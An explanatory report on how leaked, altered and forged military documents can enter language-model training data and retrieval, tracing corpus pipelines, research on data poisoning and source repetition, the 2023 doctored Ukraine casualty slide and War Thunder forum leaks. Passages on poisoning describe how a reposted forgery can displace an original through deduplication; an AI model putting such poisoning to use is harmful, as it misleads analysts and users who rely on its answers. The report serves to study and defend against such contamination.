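# Leaked, Planted and False Military Documents in AI Training Data

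## How public documents become what a model knows

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, its corpus, most of which comes from the public web. The web includes military documents. Armed forces publish manuals, budgets and press releases, insiders leak papers meant to stay secret, and other people alter those papers or forge new ones. A model that learns from the web, or searches it before answering, can pick up any of these.

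A wrong number about a country's navy does little harm to most users, but it matters more to intelligence and defence analysts, whose work is to detect patterns, form hypotheses, weigh rival interpretations and judge how much confidence to place in them, as Pfaff wrote in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026). Agencies now want models to do part of this work. The cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency expects AI to get through tasks that take days or weeks "much faster", DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). CIA deputy director Michael Ellis plans to put AI "coworkers" into analysts' software, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Their tasks would include drafting assessments and identifying patterns, with people keeping the final judgement, according to *CIA moves to embed AI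 across intelligence workflows*. The agency has already used AI to produce one report without human involvement, Semafor reported in *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). At the Pentagon, 1.5 million workers use the department's general AI service, GenAI.mil, Hale noted in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026).

An analyst who reads a forged memo can at least look at the letterhead, but someone using a model trained on that memo may never see it. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study of deliberate corruption of training data, that users may see only a summary, search result or answer that already contains the effects of the manipulated text.

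### Authentic, accurate, authorised

A document is authentic if the body named on it issued it, and accurate if its contents are true. Its release is authorised if the body that controls it agreed to make it public. These three properties are easy to confuse, but each can vary independently of the others.

In an invented example, a navy has 60 patrol boats, 25 of them fit for sea, and a ministry has written a one-page memo about this. The memo could reach the web in several ways.

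| What happened | Authentic? | Accurate? | Release authorised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk posts the ministry's memo, with the figure 25, against orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| The ministry writes a memo with the figure 40 to mislead a rival, and arranges for it to "leak" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger takes the clerk's memo, changes 25 to 40 and reposts it | Only in part | No | No |
| A forger copies the letterhead, takes the true figure 25 from a published budget hearing and adds an invented order to sail | No | In part | Does not arise |
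| The ministry publishes the figure 40 because somebody added up wrongly | Yes | No | Yes |

The clerk's memo is a leaked document, meaning a genuine one made public without permission. The stranger's version is an altered document, and the forger's is a fabricated one, which the ministry never issued. A planted document is any document that somebody puts where a chosen reader, human or machine, is likely to find it. The ministry's deceptive memo is therefore planted, and the forger's may be too. Contamination occurs when secret, altered or false documents end up in a corpus or in a store of files that a model searches.

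The deceptive memo is the hardest of these for a checker to catch. Its letterhead, signature and file history would all pass inspection, because the ministry really did write it. The forgery is fake but contains a correct figure, so an analyst who looks up the 25 will find that it is right and may then trust the sailing order too. A valid signature is evidence only of authenticity, and a secrecy stamp is weak evidence even about authorisation, since a forger can print one. Provenance, the record of where a document came from and what people did to it on the way, helps most, but very little of it survives the process that turns web pages into a corpus.

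### From web page to corpus

Suppose the stranger posts the altered memo, with its 40 boats, on a blog. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides what comes next into collecting and cleaning data, pretraining, and post-training. Leading companies disclose little about how they clean data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, disclosed each step for its model in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), so this section uses those steps to trace what could happen to the blog page. Olmo 3 is modest by current standards, but its process is common. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a model with web data up to October 2025.

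The first step is crawling. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in regular batches, uses a program that fetches pages and stores their raw code. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, the program does not run JavaScript, so the archive holds the full text of a plain blog but only an empty shell of a site that loads its articles by script. The Olmo team used 104 of these batches, up to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents.

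Extraction software then pulls the readable text out of the code and drops layout and other clutter. This removes the blog's banner, and would also remove a scanned image of the letterhead. Simple rules discard pages that come from blocklisted spam and adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or internal repetition, or are not in English. These rules, none of which tests whether a page is true, cut the collection by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents.

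Deduplication removed copies in three passes. The first removed exact copies of whole documents, leaving 12.8 billion documents. The second grouped near-identical documents, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept only the copy with the latest crawl date from each group, leaving 9.8 billion. The third cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each, and left 9.7 billion.

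The clerk's memo and the stranger's altered version differ by two digits, so the pipeline would very likely put them in the same group and keep whichever copy the crawler fetched last. A forger could therefore displace an earlier original by reposting the altered version later. A correction can be lost in the same way. If one site adds a short note calling the memo false, and the crawler later visits an uncorrected copy elsewhere, the pipeline keeps the uncorrected copy.

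Quality filters score pages by how closely they resemble chosen kinds of text, so a clearly written forgery can score well. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to tell chat answers and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, scored every page with it, and sorted the pages into 24 topics with 20 quality bands each. In one example they give, they drop the bottom 40 per cent of the material and include the top 5 per cent seven times.

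Military papers often circulate as PDFs, which the Olmo 3 team collected separately with its own crawler, focusing on academic sites. The crawler collected 238 million PDFs, of which 108 million remained after conversion, deduplication and filtering. One filter comes close to checking whether a document was authorised for release. It removes documents containing personal information if they are of a type not intended for the public, such as bank statements, but keeps conference papers that include their authors' names. It would not remove a leaked manual that contained no personal information.

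So the blog page may or may not end up in the finished corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) treat a web text's inclusion probability as the product of its chances of getting through each stage. They found that this probability was small for a single web comment.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens a little more probable next time. Olmo 3's corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages, and the larger version took about 47 days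 to complete this stage and two shorter ones that follow it. The memo's sentence about 40 boats would change the weights very slightly, and nobody could look up the page in them afterwards.

The page may appear in training again. One of the shorter stages used 100 billion tokens of better material, including a selected part of the same web crawl. It also included machine-written question-and-answer exercises drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit, so a claim that has spread to either site can recur as an answer in those exercises.

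Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of chosen documents or examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives radiological images as an example; a defence developer might choose field manuals or old assessments. Hershkovitz considers these data sets easier to influence because they are small and narrow. One bad document makes up a far larger share of a set of ten thousand than of a set of billions.

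### Reading a page when someone asks

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks how many patrol boats the navy can send out, the system searches the web or a private store of files and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages.

A website's owner can tell from the site's visitors whether pages are being collected for training or fetched to answer a question. Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, runs a robot called ClaudeBot to collect pages that may go into training. It uses Claude-User to fetch pages when a user's question calls for them, and Claude-SearchBot to index pages for search. An owner who blocks Claude-User stops the system from retrieving the site's pages for users. Blocking ClaudeBot applies only to the site's future material, so it doesn't remove anything from a model that has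 already trained on the site's pages.

If a site hosts forgeries, an operator can block it from retrieval, DFRLab notes, but text that has gone into the weights stays there until somebody retrains the model, which is very expensive. Hershkovitz mentions other remedies, such as getting a model to unlearn particular material, but considers them immature and costly. Retrieval also gives the user an address to check. However, it can spread a new forgery faster, because a document posted in the morning can appear in an answer by the afternoon, while a training run takes months to reach the public. Many systems combine retrieval with what the model learned in training, so a single paragraph can mix a sentence from a page fetched a second ago with a figure learned the year before.

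### Many copies, one source

Within a week, ten sites have copied the invented memo, a newsletter has summarised it, forum users are arguing about it, and an encyclopaedia entry cites the newsletter. A patient reader might trace all of this back to the one person who wrote the memo and count a single source. Copying is widespread on the real web. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a training data set, reports that removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion crawled documents to 41.4 billion, although some of those copies came from the crawler visiting the same pages more than once.

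Deduplication would reduce the ten copies to one but keep the newsletter, the forum thread and the encyclopaedia entry, because each puts the claim in new words. Those three would go into training as separate texts, as if they agreed independently.

A page's web address gives some clue to where the text came from because it identifies the outlet, but ordinary pretraining leaves the address out. *MAPLE* (2026) points out that this information is lost when a corpus is reduced to plain text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with the address added to each text needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test results of standard pretraining on 100 billion. But an address would identify only the newsletter, not the stranger behind it.

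Training sometimes favours the true version of a claim over a false one, but not reliably. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59 per cent, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. This amounts to no preference at any size, because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, which raised their probability a little.

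Stories that all derive from one altered memo resemble the study's consistent false rule more than its random errors. But the study tested small models on arithmetic, so its findings may not apply to the largest current models or to stories about patrol boats. The models also favored the truth over another consistent false rule, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

Repetition also affects which source a model follows when it reads conflicting documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one value, and each carried the name of an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But when a social media account's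 table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models switched to the account's version, even though the extra table was the same text from the same account.

When the researchers instead named two accounts above a single copy of the table, the models still chose the government's answer. Repeating the text changed their answers, but naming an additional source hardly did. Telling the models to disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the bias by up to 79.2 per cent. These tests made the models choose between two answers without reasoning first, so newer models that reason at length may do better.

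### Reciting a text and learning a fact

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training text closely or word for word. Researchers test for it by giving the model the opening of a document and comparing its continuation with the original. A model has learned a fact, by contrast, if it can answer a question about it, in any wording, after training on documents that contain it.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate learning facts from memorising text. They generated news articles, blog posts, encyclopaedia entries and other documents about events that never happened, and kept only questions that a strong model could not answer without the documents. They then further trained existing models on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent ordinary web text. With enough repetition, the models could recite the endings of the documents.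 But the researchers note that models very often learn facts without memorising any of the text that contained them.

Bare lists of facts improved the models' answers least, and varied documents about the same events improved them more. The researchers caution that some of their results suggest the models relied on the general character of the fiction rather than its individual facts.

A model that can complete the patrol-boat memo word for word has almost certainly trained on it or on a copy. But a model may still answer "40" without being able to recite the memo, because it trained on the newsletter, the forum thread and the encyclopaedia entry. Seeing a fact in varied sources seems to help a model retain it. An investigator who tested only for recitation would wrongly conclude that this model had not learned the figure.

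## The 2023 Discord leak and its altered copy

The invented patrol-boat memo closely resembles a real leak. In April 2023, two versions of an American briefing slide circulated online with very different numbers of soldiers killed in Ukraine. The slide was among the classified papers that Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had shared with friends on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players.

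### From a private chat to the news

Teixeira's group met on a Discord server, or chat community, called Thug Shaker Central, which had about 30 members. Snopes (2023), a fact-checking site, dates his posts there from late 2022 to mid-March 2023. At first he typed out documents, but he later photographed them, partly because the group paid too little attention to his long written posts.

Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, traced the photographs from there, and Tyshchenko (2023) summarised its findings in *Leaked US documents on Ukraine could have been posted in winter*. On 1 and 2 March a user posted more than 30 documents on a server for fans of a YouTuber called WowMao. On 4 March another user posted ten on a server for the game Minecraft, saying he had found them on the WowMao server. Hardly anyone else noticed for a month. Then on 5 April an anonymous user put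 several on the message board 4chan, and a few hours later Donbass Devushka, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, posted four images and then a fifth. The papers also spread on Twitter, and The New York Times reported the leak on 6 April.

The photographs helped investigators identify the leaker. They showed creased printouts with household objects in the background, which suggested that at least some were taken in the same place. *Stupidgate* (Sussex and Clarke, 2023) describes how investigators narrowed down a list of suspects until they found a selfie by Teixeira showing the same kitchen countertop as one of the leaked pictures. His earlier typed versions would not have contained this kind of evidence. The FBI, which was already investigating him, arrested him at his family's home on 13 April, according to *DOD assessing document disclosures and implementing mitigation measures* (Vergun). He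 pleaded guilty the following year.

### One slide, two sets of figures

Only one image, a map with a panel of statistics, appeared in both the 4chan and the Telegram posts. The statistics included the number of soldiers killed on each side since the invasion began. The Insider's *Ukraine's counterattack, wiretapping of Zelensky* gives the ranges for deaths in both versions. Atienza (2023) writes in *Did The Leaked Pentagon Documents Show Ukraine Suffered 71,000 Dead?* that Yaroslav Trofimov of The Wall Street Journal noticed that Russian vehicle losses had changed too.

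| | Original | Altered copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukrainians killed | 16,000–17,500 | 61,000–71,500 |
| Russians killed | 35,500–43,500 | 16,000–17,500 |
| Russian vehicles lost | 6,004 | 600 |

Whoever altered the document made both new death ranges from the original Ukrainian one. They used it unchanged for Russia and swapped the first two digits of each number for Ukraine, so that 16,000 became 61,000 and 17,500 became 71,500. This turned a ratio of more than two Russians killed for every Ukrainian into one of about four Ukrainians killed for every Russian.

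Bellingcat described the signs of editing in an article that *The BellingCat und the Related Phenomena* (Novakhov, 2023) reposted in full. The Telegram copy was much blurrier, its numbers were out of line, and the gaps between some numbers and letters were too wide for the font. The dates are stronger evidence, because the 4 March post on the Minecraft server already contained the slide with the lower Ukrainian figures, a month before the other version appeared on Telegram. Bellingcat could not establish whether Donbass Devushka made the change or copied it from someone else.

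Another leaked table, compiled by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, nearly matches the original slide. The table gives estimates of 15,500 to 17,500 Ukrainians and 35,500 to 43,000 Russians killed, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2023).

Some people grew suspicious without having seen the original. *Top-secret Pentagon documents on Ukraine war appear on social media* (Myre, 2023) reported on 7 April that military analysts thought the documents were genuine but probably altered in places. The Russian death toll looked far too low given what was generally known about the war. But the same report called the slide's other false number, about 71,000 Ukrainian dead, plausible, even though it was four times the top of the original range.

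### What officials would confirm

American officials confirmed that some of the papers had been altered, but would not say which. On 10 April the White House spokesman John Kirby said that at least some "have been doctored", Copp and Baldor (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *The Pentagon says that highly-classified leaked documents are a ‘very serious’ risk*. Chris Meagher, a Pentagon spokesman, said the photographs appeared to show documents "similar in format" to daily updates for senior leaders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon in full damage control mode as extent of intelligence leak unknown*. He declined to confirm that the documents were valid, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

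A week later, the Pentagon referred to an "unauthorized disclosure of classified documents" (US Department of Defense, *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*). It had effectively admitted that the leak contained real secrets, but it did not authenticate any particular page. Ukrainian presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak dismissed the leaked materials as "photoshopped". Someone relying only on official statements would have known that false figures were circulating, but could not have told which of the two slides was genuine.

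The Associated Press report made the choice harder. It printed the altered figures to illustrate the doctoring, noting that the Russian number was much lower than American officials had stated in public. It did not print the original figures, an omission Atienza criticised. It also called the numbers "casualties", which normally includes the wounded, although the slide counted only the dead.

Other outlets accepted the altered figures as genuine. Snopes noted that the Grayzone, an American website, ran stories on 71,500 Ukrainian dead. On 13 April the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that seven Ukrainians were dying for every Russian. Hilditch, in *Tucker Carlson Cites False Ukrainian Casualty Numbers*, found no support for this claim in the leaked documents. Logically's *There is no evidence that 'seven Ukrainians are being killed for every* tentatively traces it to the doctored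 versions. But those show a ratio of about four to one, so either the figure was exaggerated as people repeated it or it came from somewhere else.

### How a photograph becomes training text

None of these investigators tested a language model. How the slide could reach one is therefore an inference from the way developers build corpora.

In March 2023 a crawler had little chance of finding the documents. Aric Toler, who investigated the leak for Bellingcat, told CyberScoop that Discord "isn't really publicly archived, indexed, or searchable", unlike 4chan and, to a lesser degree, Telegram. From 5 April a crawler could have reached some of the posts, but text extraction would have dropped the photographs, including the one with the casualty figures.

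Such figures enter a text corpus only after someone has read the slide and typed them out. They appear in transcriptions, news reports, fact-checks and encyclopaedia articles, and each writer decides what to include. Even careful writers introduce small differences. Atienza gives the original Ukrainian range as 15,500 to 17,000 in one paragraph and 16,000 to 17,500 in another, apparently from mixing up the two leaked tables. A short news item can also leave out how uncertain an estimate is.

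Reposts can also mix reporting with speculation. Novakhov reposted Bellingcat's article on a blog, between lists of links and a personal theory that Russian military intelligence was probably behind the leak. An extractor could turn that page into a single document, with no break between the careful investigation and the speculation.

Some developers also run text-recognition software over images. The software would turn either slide into clean digits, removing the blur, the crooked numbers and the odd spacing. It could also misread a creased page photographed at an angle, or separate a number from the label showing whose losses it counts. Somebody who found "61,000" in the output could not tell whether a person or the software had changed the number.

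A model trained directly on images could in principle learn from the visual clues, but developers often shrink images first, which may remove those clues. Training also commonly pairs a picture with the text beside it, and for the altered slide that text might be a caption by the channel that spread it. Learning to match the picture to that caption is unlikely to teach a model to check the spacing of the digits. Finding the differences is much easier for a current model when a user shows it both slides, but the user must already have both.

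### Two texts that differ only in their numbers

Suppose somebody had typed out each version of the slide on its own web page. Removing exact duplicates would leave both pages in the data, but whether near-duplicate removal also leaves both depends on how much other text surrounds the numbers.

A common method lists every run of five words in each text, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the total number of distinct runs across both. Identical texts score 1, and the software treats a pair as duplicates if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.8.

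The edit changed at least the two ranges of deaths and the vehicle count. If each of these three entries counts as one word and they stand well apart, each falls in five runs, so 15 runs in each version have no match in the other. In a 200-word transcription, the two versions share 181 of 196 runs. Their score is 181 / (181 + 15 + 15), or 0.86, and the software would discard one of them. A 40-word caption with the same three entries has only 36 runs, of which the two versions share 21. Their score is 21 / (21 + 15 + 15), or 0.41, and the software would keep both.

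Deduplication is therefore more likely to remove one of the two versions if they are full transcriptions than if they are short captions. Olmo 3's rule would keep the version the crawler fetched last.

Deduplication helps more with the news coverage. Fortune carried the Associated Press report with the altered figures, and VOA and The Christian Science Monitor (*Document leak*) ran versions of the same story. The software could reduce the three to one. It would probably keep both fact-checks, by Snopes and Atienza, and the Grayzone's story.

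### What a model would need to prefer the original

A page giving 17,500 dead and another giving 71,500 look like conflicting estimates. Without text explaining that the second page is an edited copy of the first, a model has no good basis for preferring the lower figure. Bellingcat's article explains this, with the dates and the signs of editing, and the fact-checks do so more briefly.

Counting how often each figure appears would be a poor substitute. Atienza reported that a single tweet with the false claim had more than 900,000 views, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition alone can turn models away from a source they otherwise favour. A system that retrieves documents has a better chance because it can fetch a fact-check when somebody asks, but it may copy only part of the page into the model's input. Atienza's article opens with the false claim and gives the verdict afterwards,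 so a passage cut off too early would contain the 71,000 figure without the correction.

The model must also distinguish deaths from casualties. The Defense Intelligence Agency's table listed 124,500 to 131,000 total Ukrainian casualties, most of them wounded. The Kyiv Independent repeated Reuters' headline figure of up to 354,000 killed or injured, which adds the upper estimates for both armies. Both figures are compatible with 17,500 Ukrainian dead. A model that has learned all three numbers as "Ukraine war losses" could easily treat them as contradictory, or as confirming the higher death toll.

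Choosing the original would recover the slide's unedited figures but would not establish that they were right. The agency stated in its own table that it had "low confidence" in the loss rates for both armies, citing gaps in its information and possible bias in what Ukraine shared. That table is good evidence of the slide's original wording, but it is hardly an independent count of the dead, since both documents came from the same American intelligence system within weeks of each other. A sound answer would therefore attribute the range to a leaked American estimate from early 2023, mention the low confidence, and warn that an altered copy exists.

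### The October 2024 leak on Israeli strike plans

On 18 October 2024 a Telegram channel called Middle East Spectator posted two classified American documents, two or three days old, about Israel's preparations for a strike on Iran. Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, had printed classified papers, taken them home and passed them on. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and received a 37-month sentence.

These documents reached a public channel within days, whereas Teixeira's photographs had been on Discord for weeks. A system that searches the web could therefore have found reports of them while the strike was still being planned.

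Rahman also altered papers, but he did it to hide where they came from, while whoever edited the casualty slide wanted to change its contents. Signs of tampering are therefore a reason to look for an earlier copy, but they do not show whether the contents are false. Observers noted that one of the 2024 documents resembled papers from Teixeira's leak in style. That is weak evidence that it was genuine, because by then anyone could have copied the style from the photographs he had posted.

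## Classified manuals on the War Thunder forum

Players of the video game War Thunder have posted restricted military documents directly on a public forum, usually to win an argument, whereas Teixeira's photographs spent weeks in private chats before they reached the open web. The free game stages battles between real models of tanks, aircraft and ships, and its players care a great deal about realism. If a player thinks a tank's turret turns too slowly in the game, a page from the real manual looks like the best possible evidence.

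Gault (2026), in *‘War Thunder’ Forum, Famous for Leaking Government Secrets, Is Shutting Down*, counts almost 20 such leaks in five years. The first came from someone who claimed to command a British Challenger 2 tank and complained that the developer, Gaijin Entertainment, "didn't model it correctly". Gaijin's developers use only legally public material, so a leaked page prevents them from making the change the player wanted. TechRadar's *War Thunder fans can't stop leaking classified military documents* quotes the company's message to players: "Scandals like this are clearly not useful for our efforts".

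### The incidents from 2021 to 2026

Many of these documents were not classified, although press reports tend to describe them all that way. US officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret when they judge that its release would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security, respectively. Export controls separately limit which foreigners may receive technical data about weapons, so posting an unclassified aircraft manual on a public forum can still be illegal. Some documents also carry a distribution statement, which restricts them to certain readers, such as government agencies and their contractors. These restrictions still apply when a document already circulates widely, as UK Defence Journal has pointed out.

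| Date | Subject of the document | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2021 | Challenger 2 tank (Britain) | Classified |
| October 2021 | Leclerc tank (France) | Uncertain |
| June 2022 | Ammunition for the ZTZ-99 tank (China) | Classified |
| Late 2022 | Tiger helicopter | Export-controlled |
| 16 January 2023 | F-16 fighter | Export-controlled; its classification had expired |
| 18 January 2023 | F-15E fighter | Export-controlled |
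| Late January 2023 | Su-57 and MiG-29 fighters (Russia) | Reportedly declassified |
| 31 August 2023 | Eurofighter Typhoon | Export-controlled |
| 12 September 2023 | F-117 stealth aircraft | Export-controlled |
| 15 September 2023 | Apache helicopter | Export-controlled |
| 11 December 2023 | VT-4 tank (China, export version) | Unclassified and available elsewhere |
| 12 December 2023 | Bradley fighting vehicle | Export-controlled |
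| 15 July 2024 | T-90 and T-80 tanks (Russia) | Classified |
| 11 December 2024 | Eurofighter Typhoon (Italy) | Classified and export-controlled |
| December 2024 | Eurofighter Typhoon radar (Italy) | Classified |
| 23 June 2025 | Harrier jet | Export-controlled |
| 19 June 2026 | M1 Abrams tank | Reportedly classified |

Counting the Su-57 and the MiG-29 separately gives 18 incidents, only six of which involved documents listed as classified. Some of the dates are also uncertain, since TechRadar puts the first two leaks a month earlier. The Abrams case is unusual because a forum moderator reportedly posted the document by accident. According to *Gaijin says the M1A2 SEP V3 hull got a modest armor bump*, Gaijin published its own analysis of that tank's hull on the same day, based on weight figures, construction details and photographs.

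In the Challenger case, the player had edited the pages to look as if the British government had released them under its freedom-of-information law. The technical contents were genuine, whereas whoever altered the casualty slide in 2023 changed the figures and left the secrecy markings in place. A filter that searched a corpus for secrecy markings would have missed the Challenger pages. The moderators caught them only because the Ministry of Defence had already told Gaijin that the material was classified.

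### What deletion achieves

Gaijin prohibits players from posting classified information, export-controlled data and other defence-related material. Its *Community Guidelines* set the usual forum penalties, which start with a warning and rise to permanent read-only access after five formal warnings. The player who posted the Challenger document received a warning. Moderators banned the player who posted the Tiger document and suspended the one who posted the Typhoon radar document.

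Gaijin's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which European law requires, lists 17 enforcement measures for "Posting Classified Documents" between 17 February and 31 December 2024. The table above lists only three incidents from those months. The two counts are not directly comparable because the 17 measures cover all the company's web services, apparently include only users in the European Union, and exclude posts that moderators simply removed from the forums. One incident could also have led to several measures. Still, the gap suggests that some documents were posted and removed without any journalist noticing.

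Human moderators do all of this work on Gaijin's websites, and they typically act within about 36 hours of a complaint. If Common Crawl had fetched a thread before then, its archive would have kept the text even after Gaijin deleted the thread. The chance of this is small for any one thread, and text extraction would drop scanned pages anyway. Figures that other players typed out in their replies are more likely to remain in the archived text. In the VT-4 case, Cyber Daily's *War Thunder admins delete forum posts over sensitive military data* (2023) reported that the moderators removed the whole thread, which would have included the replies.

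War Thunder (2026) announced that Gaijin will make the forum read-only on 28 December 2026 and, after 8 February 2027, delete every post. Gault writes that the leaks are not the reason and that the discussion is moving to Discord. Crawlers can hardly reach Discord, so future leaks there are less likely to enter a corpus directly. But the deletion will also remove the original threads that an investigator would need to trace a model's claim about a tank to its source. Only copies, including any in web archives, will remain.

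### Leaked information stays classified

American officials have much less freedom to talk about leaks than a private company, which can delete a leaked manual and say why. On 7 June 2013, days after newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, the Pentagon security official Timothy Davis sent a memorandum to employees and contractors. According to *DoD Warns Employees of Classified Info in Public Domain* (Aftergood, 2013), Davis wrote that classified information on public websites or in the news remains classified until an American authority declassifies it. Staff were not to open or download such documents on unclassified government systems. Anyone who sought them out, passed them on or acknowledged their "accuracy or existence" would face sanctions.

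A leaked document stays classified even when millions of people can read it, because otherwise anyone who leaked a document would in effect have the power to declassify it. Official silence also leaves foreign readers unsure whether a document is genuine. In April 2023, two versions of the casualty slide were circulating, and a Pentagon official who told journalists which one was genuine would also have told Russia.

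American agencies had already faced this problem with WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. In 2010 it released military records from Iraq and then American diplomatic cables, all leaked by the soldier Chelsea Manning. Most agencies then blocked the site on their computers, according to MuckRock's *Can federal employees read WikiLeaks in private?*. They could not really forbid employees to visit it at home, but employees risked breaking the law if they read anything they could reasonably assume was classified.

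A few years later, WikiLeaks also published thousands of old State Department cables, which the government had properly declassified, in a more searchable form. Researchers at the National Archives wanted access to them. The Archives drafted a statement stressing that the cables had been public for years. A day later, after talking to the State Department, it replaced that line with a statement that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that they were authentic, declassified records.

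By contrast, when someone requested the Securities and Exchange Commission's WikiLeaks documents under the freedom-of-information law, the financial regulator released nearly 3,000 pages downloaded from the site and said they were publicly accessible.

### The trouble with a removal list

If an AI developer asked the Pentagon which leaked American documents to remove from its next training corpus, an honest list would confirm that every document on it was genuine. The list would also help people spot forgeries, because a paper that had circulated for years but was missing from it would look fake. To include the casualty slide, the Pentagon would have to either list the original alone, which would expose the altered copy, or list both without explanation.

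The agency could instead send fingerprints, short codes that software computes from each file. This would hide the contents from a developer that did not already have them. But a developer that had found a suspicious document could compute its code and look for a match, which would confirm that the document was genuine. Ordinary fingerprints also fail when a single character changes, so they would miss a retyped cable or a scan with one misread letter. Looser matching would find more copies but also let the developer confirm more guesses. The agency could pad the list with forgeries and harmless papers so that a match would not prove anything, but the developer would then delete some useful text and have to trust a list it could not check.

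A developer without a list would have to search for the documents itself. If it held a defence contract, its staff could face sanctions for searching under a strict reading of the 2013 memorandum, even if they intended to delete what they found.

Cooperation is still possible. Britain's Ministry of Defence warned Gaijin about the Challenger documents in advance, and Gaijin's moderators said that Italy's defence ministry had confirmed to the company that disclosing the Typhoon data was illegal. The American memorandum does not bind those governments, and each dealt with a small amount of material at one company. An American agency could perhaps do something similar by briefing a few employees who hold security clearances. A public list that every developer could use, including those who release their corpora openly, seems much less likely, because publishing it would officially acknowledge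 each leak.

### Whether a model can become classified

It is also unsettled what should happen to a model that has already been trained on leaked secrets. Davis wrote his memorandum for people who open documents, years before the first chatbots built on large language models. A model's weights contain no document that anyone could open, but the model may be able to reproduce the text of one.

The model could be classified at the level of the most secret text in its corpus, following the rule that publication does not declassify a document. That would also classify a great many models trained on the web, perhaps including those that Pentagon staff use every day, and it would require knowing what is in corpora that developers mostly do not disclose. Alternatively, the model could be treated as unclassified because everything in it was already public, but the memorandum rejects that reasoning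 for documents.

Judging a model by its answers seems more practical, but a correct answer about a secret weapon could come from a leaked manual, a newspaper report or a lucky guess. An official who marked the answer as secret would also be confirming that it was right.

When a chatbot retrieves web pages, its operator can block a source, but a person who asks a harmless question does not choose which pages it retrieves. If a chatbot fetched a leaked cable on a government computer, it is unclear whether the employee using it would have "accessed" the cable in the sense Davis meant.

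#### Harmless facts in combination

Even a corpus with no leaked documents may yield sensitive information, because facts that are harmless one at a time can become sensitive once somebody puts them together. Officials call this classification by compilation. In the invented navy of 60 patrol boats, a shipyard's newsletter might name the boats under repair, a town council might announce a homecoming parade for some of the crews, and a fuel supplier might publish its delivery dates. Somebody could combine these to work out the week when the fewest boats are on patrol.

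Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, in *DISC*, put the idea into a formula. One would expect a document to be as secret as its most secret paragraph:

level(document) = max level(paragraph)

They replace the equals sign with "at least", because several paragraphs may together reveal more than any one of them:

level(document) ≥ max level(paragraph)

The same applies to a paragraph and its sentences. Their formula gives only a minimum, so somebody still has to consider the combinations. A careful official can do that for a single document, but the Olmo 3 web collection still had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, which makes about 47 quintillion possible pairs and far more groups of three.

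*Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* (Ahmadi, Green and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a team at an American defence contractor, argues that a model could exceed its intended classification level in this way and become useless for its original purpose. The question becomes pressing if armed forces train models on classified data, as some American officials plan to.

Their own experiment gives this worry only weak support. They took 15 unpublished design documents for a piece of software and treated the name of the tool used to build it as the secret. Nine of the documents mentioned the tool. The team removed the name and any obvious hints from four of these, which eliminated about 70 per cent of all the references, and left the other five untouched. They turned the documents into 1,568 questions and answers and fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on them. When they asked the model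 which software the developers had used, it answered correctly.

The model did not need to combine harmless facts because five documents still contained the answer. This single-question test shows that incomplete redaction can fail. To show inference by compilation, the team would have had to remove the name from all nine documents and ask again.

A reasonable objection to treating a model trained only on public text as a secret compilation is that a rival can collect the same pages and train a similar model, so restricting one copy would protect little. The counterargument is that the work of combining the pages was itself a barrier, which a widely available model lowers for people who could never have combined them on their own.

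### Secrets that have turned up in training data

The best count of any kind of secret on the crawled web is of passwords and the access keys that programs use to log in to online services. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched for them in the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, which held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. Its software tried each candidate and counted only those that worked. It found 11,908 of them on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Nearly two thirds appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

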